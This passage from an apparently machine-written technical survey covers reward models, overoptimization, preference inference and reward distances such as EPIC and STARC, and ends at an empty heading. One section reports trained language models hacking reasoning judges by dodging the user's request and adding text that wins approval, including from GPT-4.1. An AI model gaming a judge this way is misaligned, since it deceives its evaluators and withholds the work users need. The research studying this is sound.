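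Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance from the Model Spec but kept safety boundaries and updated the rules for resolving conflicts between instructions. This division makes sense if a capable model can choose a suitable tone by itself but could do serious damage by misjudging a safety boundary.

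OpenAI changed how it writes guidance, but this does not show that models trained on general values behave better. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases, where a general value most needs explaining.

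## How flexible a learned reward model should be

A judge that applies written principles relies on what it already learned about good behaviour. A designer can instead train a model on direct evidence of what people want. The designer must then decide how flexible to make the model, meaning how many reward functions it can represent.

### Learning from comparisons and demonstrations

For language models, the evidence usually consists of comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual assumption about these choices, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, people prefer y to another answer z with probability

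1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, z)])).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to every reward would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Evidence can also come from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes a person and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common assumptions: the person acts optimally, chooses better actions more often than worse ones (Boltzmann rationality), or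 maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (maximal causal entropy).

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the highest expected return available after that action and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the corridor, moving forward from A gives a return of 0.81, and waiting one step first gives 0.73. If β is 10, the person moves forward 69% of the time.

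### A few features or a neural network

The least flexible reward models are weighted sums of a few features, and they cannot represent some goals. Suppose people prefer short answers to simple questions and long answers to complicated ones. A designer uses two features, whether the question is complicated and whether the answer is long. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, so the first feature cancels out and only the weight on length affects the choice. The model must therefore favor long answers for every question or short answers for every question. A third feature for long answers to complicated questions would fix this, but the designer has to think of it. The model could then, for example, subtract 1 for any long answer and add 2 if the question is also complicated.

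A neural network can discover such combinations by itself. To build a reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on comparisons. Even if they trained only the new layer, the reward would be a weighted sum of thousands of features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA). Unless the comparisons are redundant, 4,096 weights can fit all 4,000 choices in a dataset, even if people made them by tossing a coin.

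More data averages out random noise, but it does not remove a consistent pattern in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a dataset in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to reward length, and an agent trained on it writes answers far longer than any in the dataset, at lengths where writing more no longer helps.

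### Why a small average error can be costly

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out data of the same kind as its training data, but a good result on that test does not guarantee a good agent. In this example, the reward model is exactly right about two kinds of answer and badly wrong about a rare third kind.

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
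| Careful | 49.99% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hasty | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare trick | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is 0.0001, but an agent that maximizes the learned reward always uses the trick, so its regret is 0.8. If the trick were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

A low enough average error limits regret if the data cover everything the agent can do. Suppose every possible answer makes up at least a share q of the data and the average error is ε. The agent picks the wrong answer only if the model underrates the best answer, overrates the chosen one, or both. Those two errors add up to at most ε/q, so the regret is also at most ε/q. With q at 0.0001, as in the table, the average error must be below 0.00001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. A language model can write far more answers than any dataset contains, so nearly all of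 them have a share of 0 and the bound no longer limits regret.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly such errors do damage. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

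The reference judge's score first rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in the reference judge's score, and d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. We calculate d as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number α describes how much early optimization helps, and β (unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality) describes how fast the benefit wears off.

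With best-of-n, the score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). For example, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak score is 1, and the designer reaches it by choosing among about 150 answers. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and comes at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

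Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the size grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data gave a substantial improvement, while going through the same data four times gave none. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same error on held-out data withstand optimization equally well, whether the low error comes from size or from data.

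In these experiments, flexibility made reward models more robust. The size of the language model trained against them mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the score mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, as in the example about length. Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so selecting answers with a higher proxy reward raises the true reward more slowly than the proxy but never lowers it.

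They also warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Newer reward models are often full language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reasoning makes them safer to train on. The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges to train three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

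Judges that gave a score without reasoning all led to severe reward hacking. With larger judges, the hacking came later and the reference score peaked higher, much as Gao and colleagues found, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it. With judges that had learned to reason at length by copying the reference judge's reasoning, the reference score kept rising until the end of training.

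| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Result by the reference judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 40 tokens | 79.9 | more severe than with 200 tokens |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | better, but below long reasoning on average |
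| 8B, copied reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | score keeps rising |
| 4B, copied long reasoning | 85.9 | score keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge did not predict how well the models trained on it scored. The 4B reasoning judge had slightly lower agreement than the 14B judge, but the models trained on it scored much higher than those trained on the 14B judge.

However, when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the trained models had earned their high scores by avoiding the user's request and adding text that led the judge to approve. One model did this consistently in the 100 answers they checked. Describing the trick in the reference judge's instructions did not help the judge detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which serves as the judge in a widely used benchmark. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the output of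 a model with 8 billion parameters over that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges picked up the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Tricks that worked on a judge without reasoning failed on the reference judge, which exposed the hacking, but tricks that worked on a reasoning judge also worked on the reference judge. On this reading, the reasoning judges made the hacking harder to detect without improving the trained models. The result also weakens any experiment that treats a stronger model's score as the true reward, unless somebody reads the answers.

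### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

The usual measure of a reward model's quality is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on how much the scores differ across the answers the language model tends to give. Suppose a language model usually gives one of two answers, and the reward model scores the better one 0.501 and the worse one 0.500. The ranking is correct, but such a small difference provides only a weak training signal.

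How quickly a language model improves depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for the answers it is likely to give. The paper proves that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is ten times larger. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow if the rewards for likely answers are close together. It can be fast even when the reward model ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, as long as one good answer gets a much higher reward than all the others.

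In the experiments, a separate reward model stood in for the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the true reward, so that it ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. They put all the rewards on the same scale and used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow.

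At first, training on some of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse. Razin and colleagues therefore still consider accuracy desirable, because it usually makes reward hacking less likely.

The choice of answers in the accuracy test also matters. A reward model trained only on answers from other models correctly ranked 76% of pairs from those models, but only 59% of pairs from the language model it was meant to train. Reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. When the researchers compared four public reward models, they also found that different ones worked best for different language models. A designer should therefore test a reward model on answers from the language model it will train,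 and check both how often it ranks them correctly and how clearly it separates them.

### Limiting what the model can use

A designer can restrict the information that reaches the reward model's output instead of making the model smaller. An information bottleneck makes the network compress each answer into a short internal summary and penalizes it for keeping more than it needs to predict people's choices. This should discourage the network from memorizing details of particular answers. The bottleneck is less likely to stop it from relying on an answer's length, because length takes little information to store and often predicts what people choose.

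A reward model can have a separate head for length. The network produces two scores whose sum has to predict people's choices. Training pushes one score to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it, and the designer uses only the second to train the agent. This makes sense if length and quality are related only because they share a cause. Gao and colleagues suggest informativeness as such a cause, since informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. However, the method also discards any genuine preference for longer or shorter answers.

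Removing one shortcut can also shift the pressure to others, as it did when Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a model overconfident.

Liu and colleagues' rubrics were a milder attempt to control what a judge bases its scores on. The reference judge wrote criteria for each prompt, and the 14B judge used them both while learning to score and while supplying the reward. The criteria raised its agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 afterward, and the models trained on its scores still learned to hack the reward.

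### Why simplicity cannot separate wants from mistakes

Another way to limit a reward model is to prefer the simplest reward that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails if the algorithm must also work out how rational the person is.

We can describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and bad habits. Even an algorithm given the person's exact policy π can infer only that p(R) = π, and many pairs of p and R satisfy this equation. For example, somebody who smokes but would rather be healthy could have the same policy as somebody who prefers to smoke and acts on that preference.

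| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| mostly sensible, but weak against cravings | health and long life | wants to quit and often fails |
| ignores the reward and always produces π | 0 for everything | wants nothing and acts from habit |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | wants every cigarette |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | hates every action and always picks the worst |
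| the sensible planner with the reward's sign reversed | illness and early death | wants to be ill and is bad at it |

All five pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing the smoker for longer or in other situations would not help to choose between them. An AI that chose the wrong pair could also perform badly under the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that if nothing is known about the reward, any policy an AI follows will have at least half of the largest possible regret under some possible reward.

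Choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour would not reliably identify the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains a program for π, because running p on R produces π. A few more lines of code can turn that program into any of the three pairs in the middle of the table, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. The last pair is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

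They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the three in the middle. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each is, and behaviour alone does not contain this information. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours wrong answers.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to reasonable languages, meaning those in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code. Someone designing a language to favour the sensible pair would already have to know which pair that is.

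Asking the smoker would still require an assumption about the planner, because an answer is another piece of behaviour and we would have to assume it is sincere and well informed. People also assess their own rationality differently depending on how the question is worded.

Yet people often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, and that an algorithm needs some of these too. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what they value more, which rules out the last two rows of the table. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but found this had significant practical difficulties.

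### When the assumption about people is slightly wrong

Any assumption about people that is simple enough to write down will be at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove how much such errors can affect the inferred reward.

If people are Boltzmann-rational and the algorithm is given β, γ and the environment, unlimited data reveal how the true reward ranks all policies. People's mistakes help because the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action is, whereas optimal behaviour shows only which action is best. The ranking is still correct if the algorithm uses the wrong β. For example, if β is 10 and the algorithm uses 5, the learned reward is twice as large but ranks every policy in the same way.

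Getting gamma wrong is much more serious. An algorithm that assumes a gamma of 0.89 cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward plus the potential-based term 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because both would produce the same behaviour if gamma were 0.89. If gamma is really 0.9, the intermediate terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state s after the start adds −0.01Φ(s) to the return, before discounting. Suppose Φ is −1,000 for cell B of the corridor and 0 everywhere else. Each step that ends in B then earns an extra 10, while the goal is worth 1, so the best policy is to stay in B forever. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in gamma or in the assumed effects of actions on the environment, however small, can leave the learned reward at least about half the maximum possible distance from the true one.

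Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be enough. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 10 has a reward of 0.001 for entering the goal. In cell C, this person moves forward 50.0% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a reward of −0.001. These rewards are opposites, but an algorithm would need a lot of data to tell them apart. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not solve this, because adding the same large potential-based term to both makes them larger without changing the behaviour.

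These worst-case results show that a very wrong reward can fit the data, but not how often an algorithm would choose it. A designer who knows something about the true reward can rule out some of the bad cases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that restricting only the true reward or only the rewards the algorithm may return makes little difference. Restricting both can help. If the designer knows that the true reward is given for only one kind of step, such as entering the goal, the algorithm can reject the reward that favours cell B, because that reward is also given for other steps. This removes the counterexample but does not guarantee that the learned reward will be right.

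The same reasoning applies to simplicity. Suppose the true reward has low complexity with 95% probability, and the algorithm returns a low-complexity reward whenever one fits. The learned reward is then close to the true one with at least 95% probability, provided the behavioural model's errors do little harm within the set of low-complexity rewards. This condition is hard to meet, and the designer has to check it for each behavioural model.

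This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, whose algorithm has to find the planner and the reward together and can make the pair simpler by moving everything into one of them. Here the designer has already fixed the planner, so a preference for simplicity affects only the reward. Low complexity is a reasonable assumption for a narrow task like reaching a goal, but it is false for human values if Yudkowsky is right about them.

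## Comparing simple and rich rewards

If a designer cannot choose between two candidate rewards on simplicity alone, they have to compare them in other ways. Testing them by training an agent on each is slow, and the result often depends on the training setup, so it makes sense to do this last, after choosing a measure of success, working out some returns by hand and calculating how different the two rewards are.

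### Choosing the measure first

The return under either the simple or the rich reward function is a poor measure of success, because one of the two agents was trained to maximize it. The designer needs a separate measure and should choose it before seeing any results. In their grid world, Booth and colleagues used the number of steps the agent spent without hunger.

One measure of performance may not be enough. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives an example from California, where companies must report how often a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car. A cautious safety driver takes over more often, which lowers the miles per takeover but raises the miles per collision, so the two figures together are more informative than either alone.

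The designer should still record each agent's return under its own training reward to help explain failures. When an agent does badly by the outside measure, the designer can take a trajectory (a record of one episode) that everyone agrees is good and calculate its return under the training reward. If that return is higher than the agent's, the agent failed to learn; if it is lower, the reward is at fault. Of the eight publications with shaped rewards that the driving survey examined closely, only three reported returns. For the others, it is hard to tell whether cars crashed because the agents had learned poorly or because the reward made crashing worthwhile.

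### Ranking trajectories by hand

The same kind of calculation can expose a bad reward function before training. The designer picks two trajectories, one of which people would clearly prefer, and checks whether the preferred one has the higher return.

For driving, the survey compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 for each kilometre of progress and −10 for a collision, and the trip is 30 kilometres long. Crashing halfway has a return of 15 − 10 = 5 and staying parked has a return of 0, so this reward ranks the crash higher. Of the nine published rewards for which the researchers could do this calculation, seven also wrongly ranked the crash higher.

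A collision penalty of 100 passes this test, since crashing halfway then has a return of −85. But it may still allow too much risk. A car that completes the trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway has an expected return of 30p − 85(1 − p). This is 0, the same as staying parked, when p is about 0.74. At this value, the car averages one collision every 100 kilometres. More generally, if each kilometre earns 1, a penalty of N makes driving worthwhile for any car that averages more than N kilometres between collisions.

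Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the survey's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

A designer might object that an untrained agent would learn never to move if the penalty were realistic. To avoid this, the survey suggests starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training.

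Other checks in the survey catch problems typical of either simple or rich rewards. Simple rewards tend to leave things out. For example, a reward for progress alone ignores how hard the car brakes, and therefore passenger comfort. Rich rewards may count the same thing twice, as when one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs. They also tend to include advice about how to drive. Thirteen of the 19 publications in the survey had terms of this kind, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

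To compare two candidates on more than a few pairs, a designer can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the designer ranks the same pairs by their returns. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it, the score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P counts the pairs on which the two rankings agree, Q those on which they disagree, X those that only the reward ties, and Y those that only the person ties. With eight agreements, one disagreement and one tie by the reward, the score is 7/√(10 × 9), or about 0.74. A score of 1 means that the rankings match and −1 that they are opposites. Returns depend on gamma, so the score applies to a reward and a discount factor together.

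All these checks depend on which trajectories people think to test. Useful ones include doing nothing, succeeding in a harmful way, and repeating whichever rewarded step is easiest to repeat. Editing answers and rescoring them is a similar check for rubrics.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A potential-based term can change every number in a reward without changing how policies rank, so comparing the two rewards number by number would not work. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes such terms before comparing rewards.

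Suppose a delivery robot can be at a depot or at a customer's door, and on each step it chooses where to be next. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.9. A simple reward gives 1 for each trip from the depot to the customer. The table compares this reward with three richer ones.

| Reward | Stay at depot | Depot to customer | Customer to depot | Stay at customer | EPIC distance from the simple reward |
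|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a potential of 1 at the customer | 0 | 1.9 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| With a small bonus for waiting at the customer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 for every step that ends at the customer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The first step in calculating EPIC is to remove any shaping. For a move from state s to state s′, the adjusted reward is

R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm.

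Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s when the next state is picked at random, and m is the average reward over all moves. The general formula also averages over actions. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. Adding γm(s′) likewise cancels the effect of changing the potential of the next state, s′.

Under the simple reward, the averages are 0.5 for the depot, 0 for the customer and 0.25 overall. The adjusted rewards, in the order of the table's columns, are −0.275, 0.275, 0.225 and −0.225. Under the potential-based reward, the corresponding averages are 0.95, −0.55 and 0.2. The adjusted reward for a delivery is then 1.9 − 0.495 − 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.275, the same as under the simple reward, and the other three adjusted rewards also match.

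The second step is to correlate the two sets of adjusted rewards. If ρ is their correlation, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Identical rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

The last reward in the table has a correlation of only 0.10 with the simple one. Its best policy is to reach the customer and stay there. This makes one delivery and has a true return of 1, compared with 5.26 for a robot that keeps delivering. The small waiting bonus changes the ranking of some worse policies but not the best policy. Without the first step, the distance from the simple reward would be 0.19 for the potential-based reward and only 0.05 for the waiting bonus, so the potential-based reward would look like the bigger change even though it is harmless.

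Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. An agent that follows the best policy for one reward has a regret under the other of at most

16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ measures the size of the reward by which regret is judged. K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the coverage distribution, the set of moves used to calculate the correlation. The bound is very loose. For the waiting bonus it exceeds 30, although the actual regret is 0 and no policy could lose more than 5.26. The bound implies that regret approaches 0 as the distance does, but it gives no practical threshold for a safe distance.

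The distance was more informative in experiments. The researchers trained agents to get round a wall to a goal. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, earned true returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 earned by agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, earned −27 and −31. The pattern also held in a maze with the wall in a different place.

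EPIC can also reveal differences between rewards that training would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two grid-world rewards that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy takes a detour away from a cliff under one reward but not under the other. Agents trained without slipping would behave identically under both rewards, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

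### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC averages over next states, including those the agent could not reach in one step. This is harmless when the reward is a formula, but a learned reward may return arbitrary numbers for moves unlike any in its training data, such as a household robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed DARD, which averages over moves that a model of the environment predicts to be possible or nearly possible.

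In one test by Wulfe and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on one learned reward did as well as agents trained on a shaped version of the true reward. The learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC but only 0.03 under DARD. In another test, with a robot arm, agents trained on two learned rewards had true returns of 82 and 33. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 differed only slightly despite the large gap in returns. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes tiny steps and is rewarded for being near its goal.

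Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculates its value function V. The adjusted reward for an action is the average, over the states it may lead to, of

R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

STARC then scales the adjusted rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. For the delivery robot, its adjusted rewards are the same as EPIC's because every move is possible. The methods differ when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for tossing a fair coin and another gives 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Both have an expected reward of 1, so STARC treats them as equivalent, but EPIC does not.

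A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, which is close to the strict standard for an unhackable proxy. For larger distances, suppose an agent switches from any policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high. The true return it loses is at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

where U is a constant. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, on the loss from the worst such switch. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

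| Distance | Differences it ignores | What it needs | Proven limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | shaping and scale | rewards for moves between any two states | upper bound, in proportion to the size of the reward |
| DARD | shaping and scale | a model of the environment | none |
| STARC | shaping, scale, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes | samples from the environment | upper and lower bounds, in proportion to the range of returns |

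EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be misleading because a large potential-based term makes a reward bigger without widening the gap between the best and worst policies. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC.

STARC's guarantee holds for one particular environment. If the coin is biased instead of fair, the two coin rewards are no longer equivalent. A designer who expects the environment to change therefore has a reason to prefer EPIC. STARC is also hard to estimate in large environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. They attribute the excess to noise, and the estimates still put four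 rewards in the expected order.

### When a small distance misleads

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to defeat their own distance measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more than the real goal does. Agents that act at random rarely go there, and expert agents almost never do. When the coverage distribution consisted of random agents' moves, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than either of the good learned rewards, but agents trained on it had a true return of −30. With a mixture of random and expert moves, the distance rose to 0.40. The same problem occurs when a reward model's average error fails to reveal a rare trick, and no distance can solve it for moves that are missing from the data.

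The designer usually has no true reward to measure a candidate reward's distance from. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances particularly for datasets that include true rewards. Without a true reward, the designer can only measure how far apart the candidates are. If two candidates are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward, but the distance doesn't show which one.

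### Comparing rewards for language models

Removing shaping is easy when a language model gets one prompt and gives one answer. A potential-based term can then depend only on the prompt, so subtracting the average reward of the answers to each prompt removes it. For example, if one reward function scores two answers to the same prompt as 1 and 3, and another scores them as 6 and 8, both pairs of scores become −1 and 1 after the subtraction.

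*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this adjustment to predict the result of training on a new reward. The method starts with several copies of a model, each trained on a different reward. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the best policy for it comes from a weighted combination of the copies' log-probabilities for each answer. The weights come from a regression on a small set of scored answers. A check on held-out answers estimates how well the existing copies cover the new reward, so a designer can tell when the prediction is unreliable. For combined rewards, the method recovered most of the gain from actual training.

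In one experiment, training a small model on 20 different rewards produced policies that varied in about half as many independent ways as the rewards did. Two rewards can therefore look quite different and still produce similar models.

Subtracting each prompt's average reward is safe only if the reward will be used to compare answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but can completely change which answers score highest across a pool of prompts.

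*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied EPIC to reward models that judge images and found that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Most comparisons of reward models for text still rely on accuracy, which can be a weak guide to how well the language models trained on them perform. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their choices and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy and trained model performance across three benchmarks. On one of the benchmarks, a score that also accounts for the quality of the explanation had a correlation of 0.95. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For training, it also matters whether the reward model and the language model come from the same model family.

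A designer can instead measure a reward on the answers the model gives during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 answers per run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Yet this better reward only partly led to a better model. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so the model could learn little from either of the rewards being compared.

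### How much the training setup matters

Most people choose between rewards by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their most recent reward this way. The researchers used their grid world of hunger and thirst to study how this can go wrong.

They gave each of the four numbers in a reward one of nine values from −1 to 1 and excluded combinations that obviously encouraged the agent to stay hungry, which left 5,196 rewards. Each reward's score was the number of steps the agent spent not hungry during all of training, averaged over ten agents. They compared algorithms on only 107 rewards because PPO, A2C and DDQN train neural networks and are much slower than Q-learning.

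| Setups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gamma of 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Gamma of 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Gamma of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

A reward's performance in one setup barely predicted its performance in another. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a gamma of 0.8, agents spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger, but with a gamma of 0.99 they spent only 5,000 to 20,000. The simplest of the 107 rewards, which gave 1 for every step without hunger, was the best for PPO and A2C, but other rewards did better for DDQN and Q-learning.

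Chance probably explains part of the disorder, since noise alone lowers a rank correlation. One reward had an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers trained 30 new agents with each algorithm, the gap was still significant, but the plausible range for DDQN was 95,000 to 183,000, well below the original average. The most extreme of many results is usually less extreme when the experiment is repeated.

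Their study of 30 participants tested whether designers make this mistake. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those with the ten best agents earned a bonus. They tried 4.1 rewards on average. For 53% of participants, the final reward failed to encode the task in some layouts. Many had also abandoned a better reward. The researchers retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, agents trained on an earlier reward spent at least 20,000 more steps without hunger, out of a million, than agents trained on the final one.

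By this definition, 15 of 22 people (68%) had overfitted. The count covers only those who tried several rewards and whose final one worked in at least the easy layouts. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The 68% may be too high, because comparing three algorithms gives three opportunities for a gap to appear by chance, and 20,000 steps is a small margin given how much the scores varied between runs.

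### What a fair comparison needs

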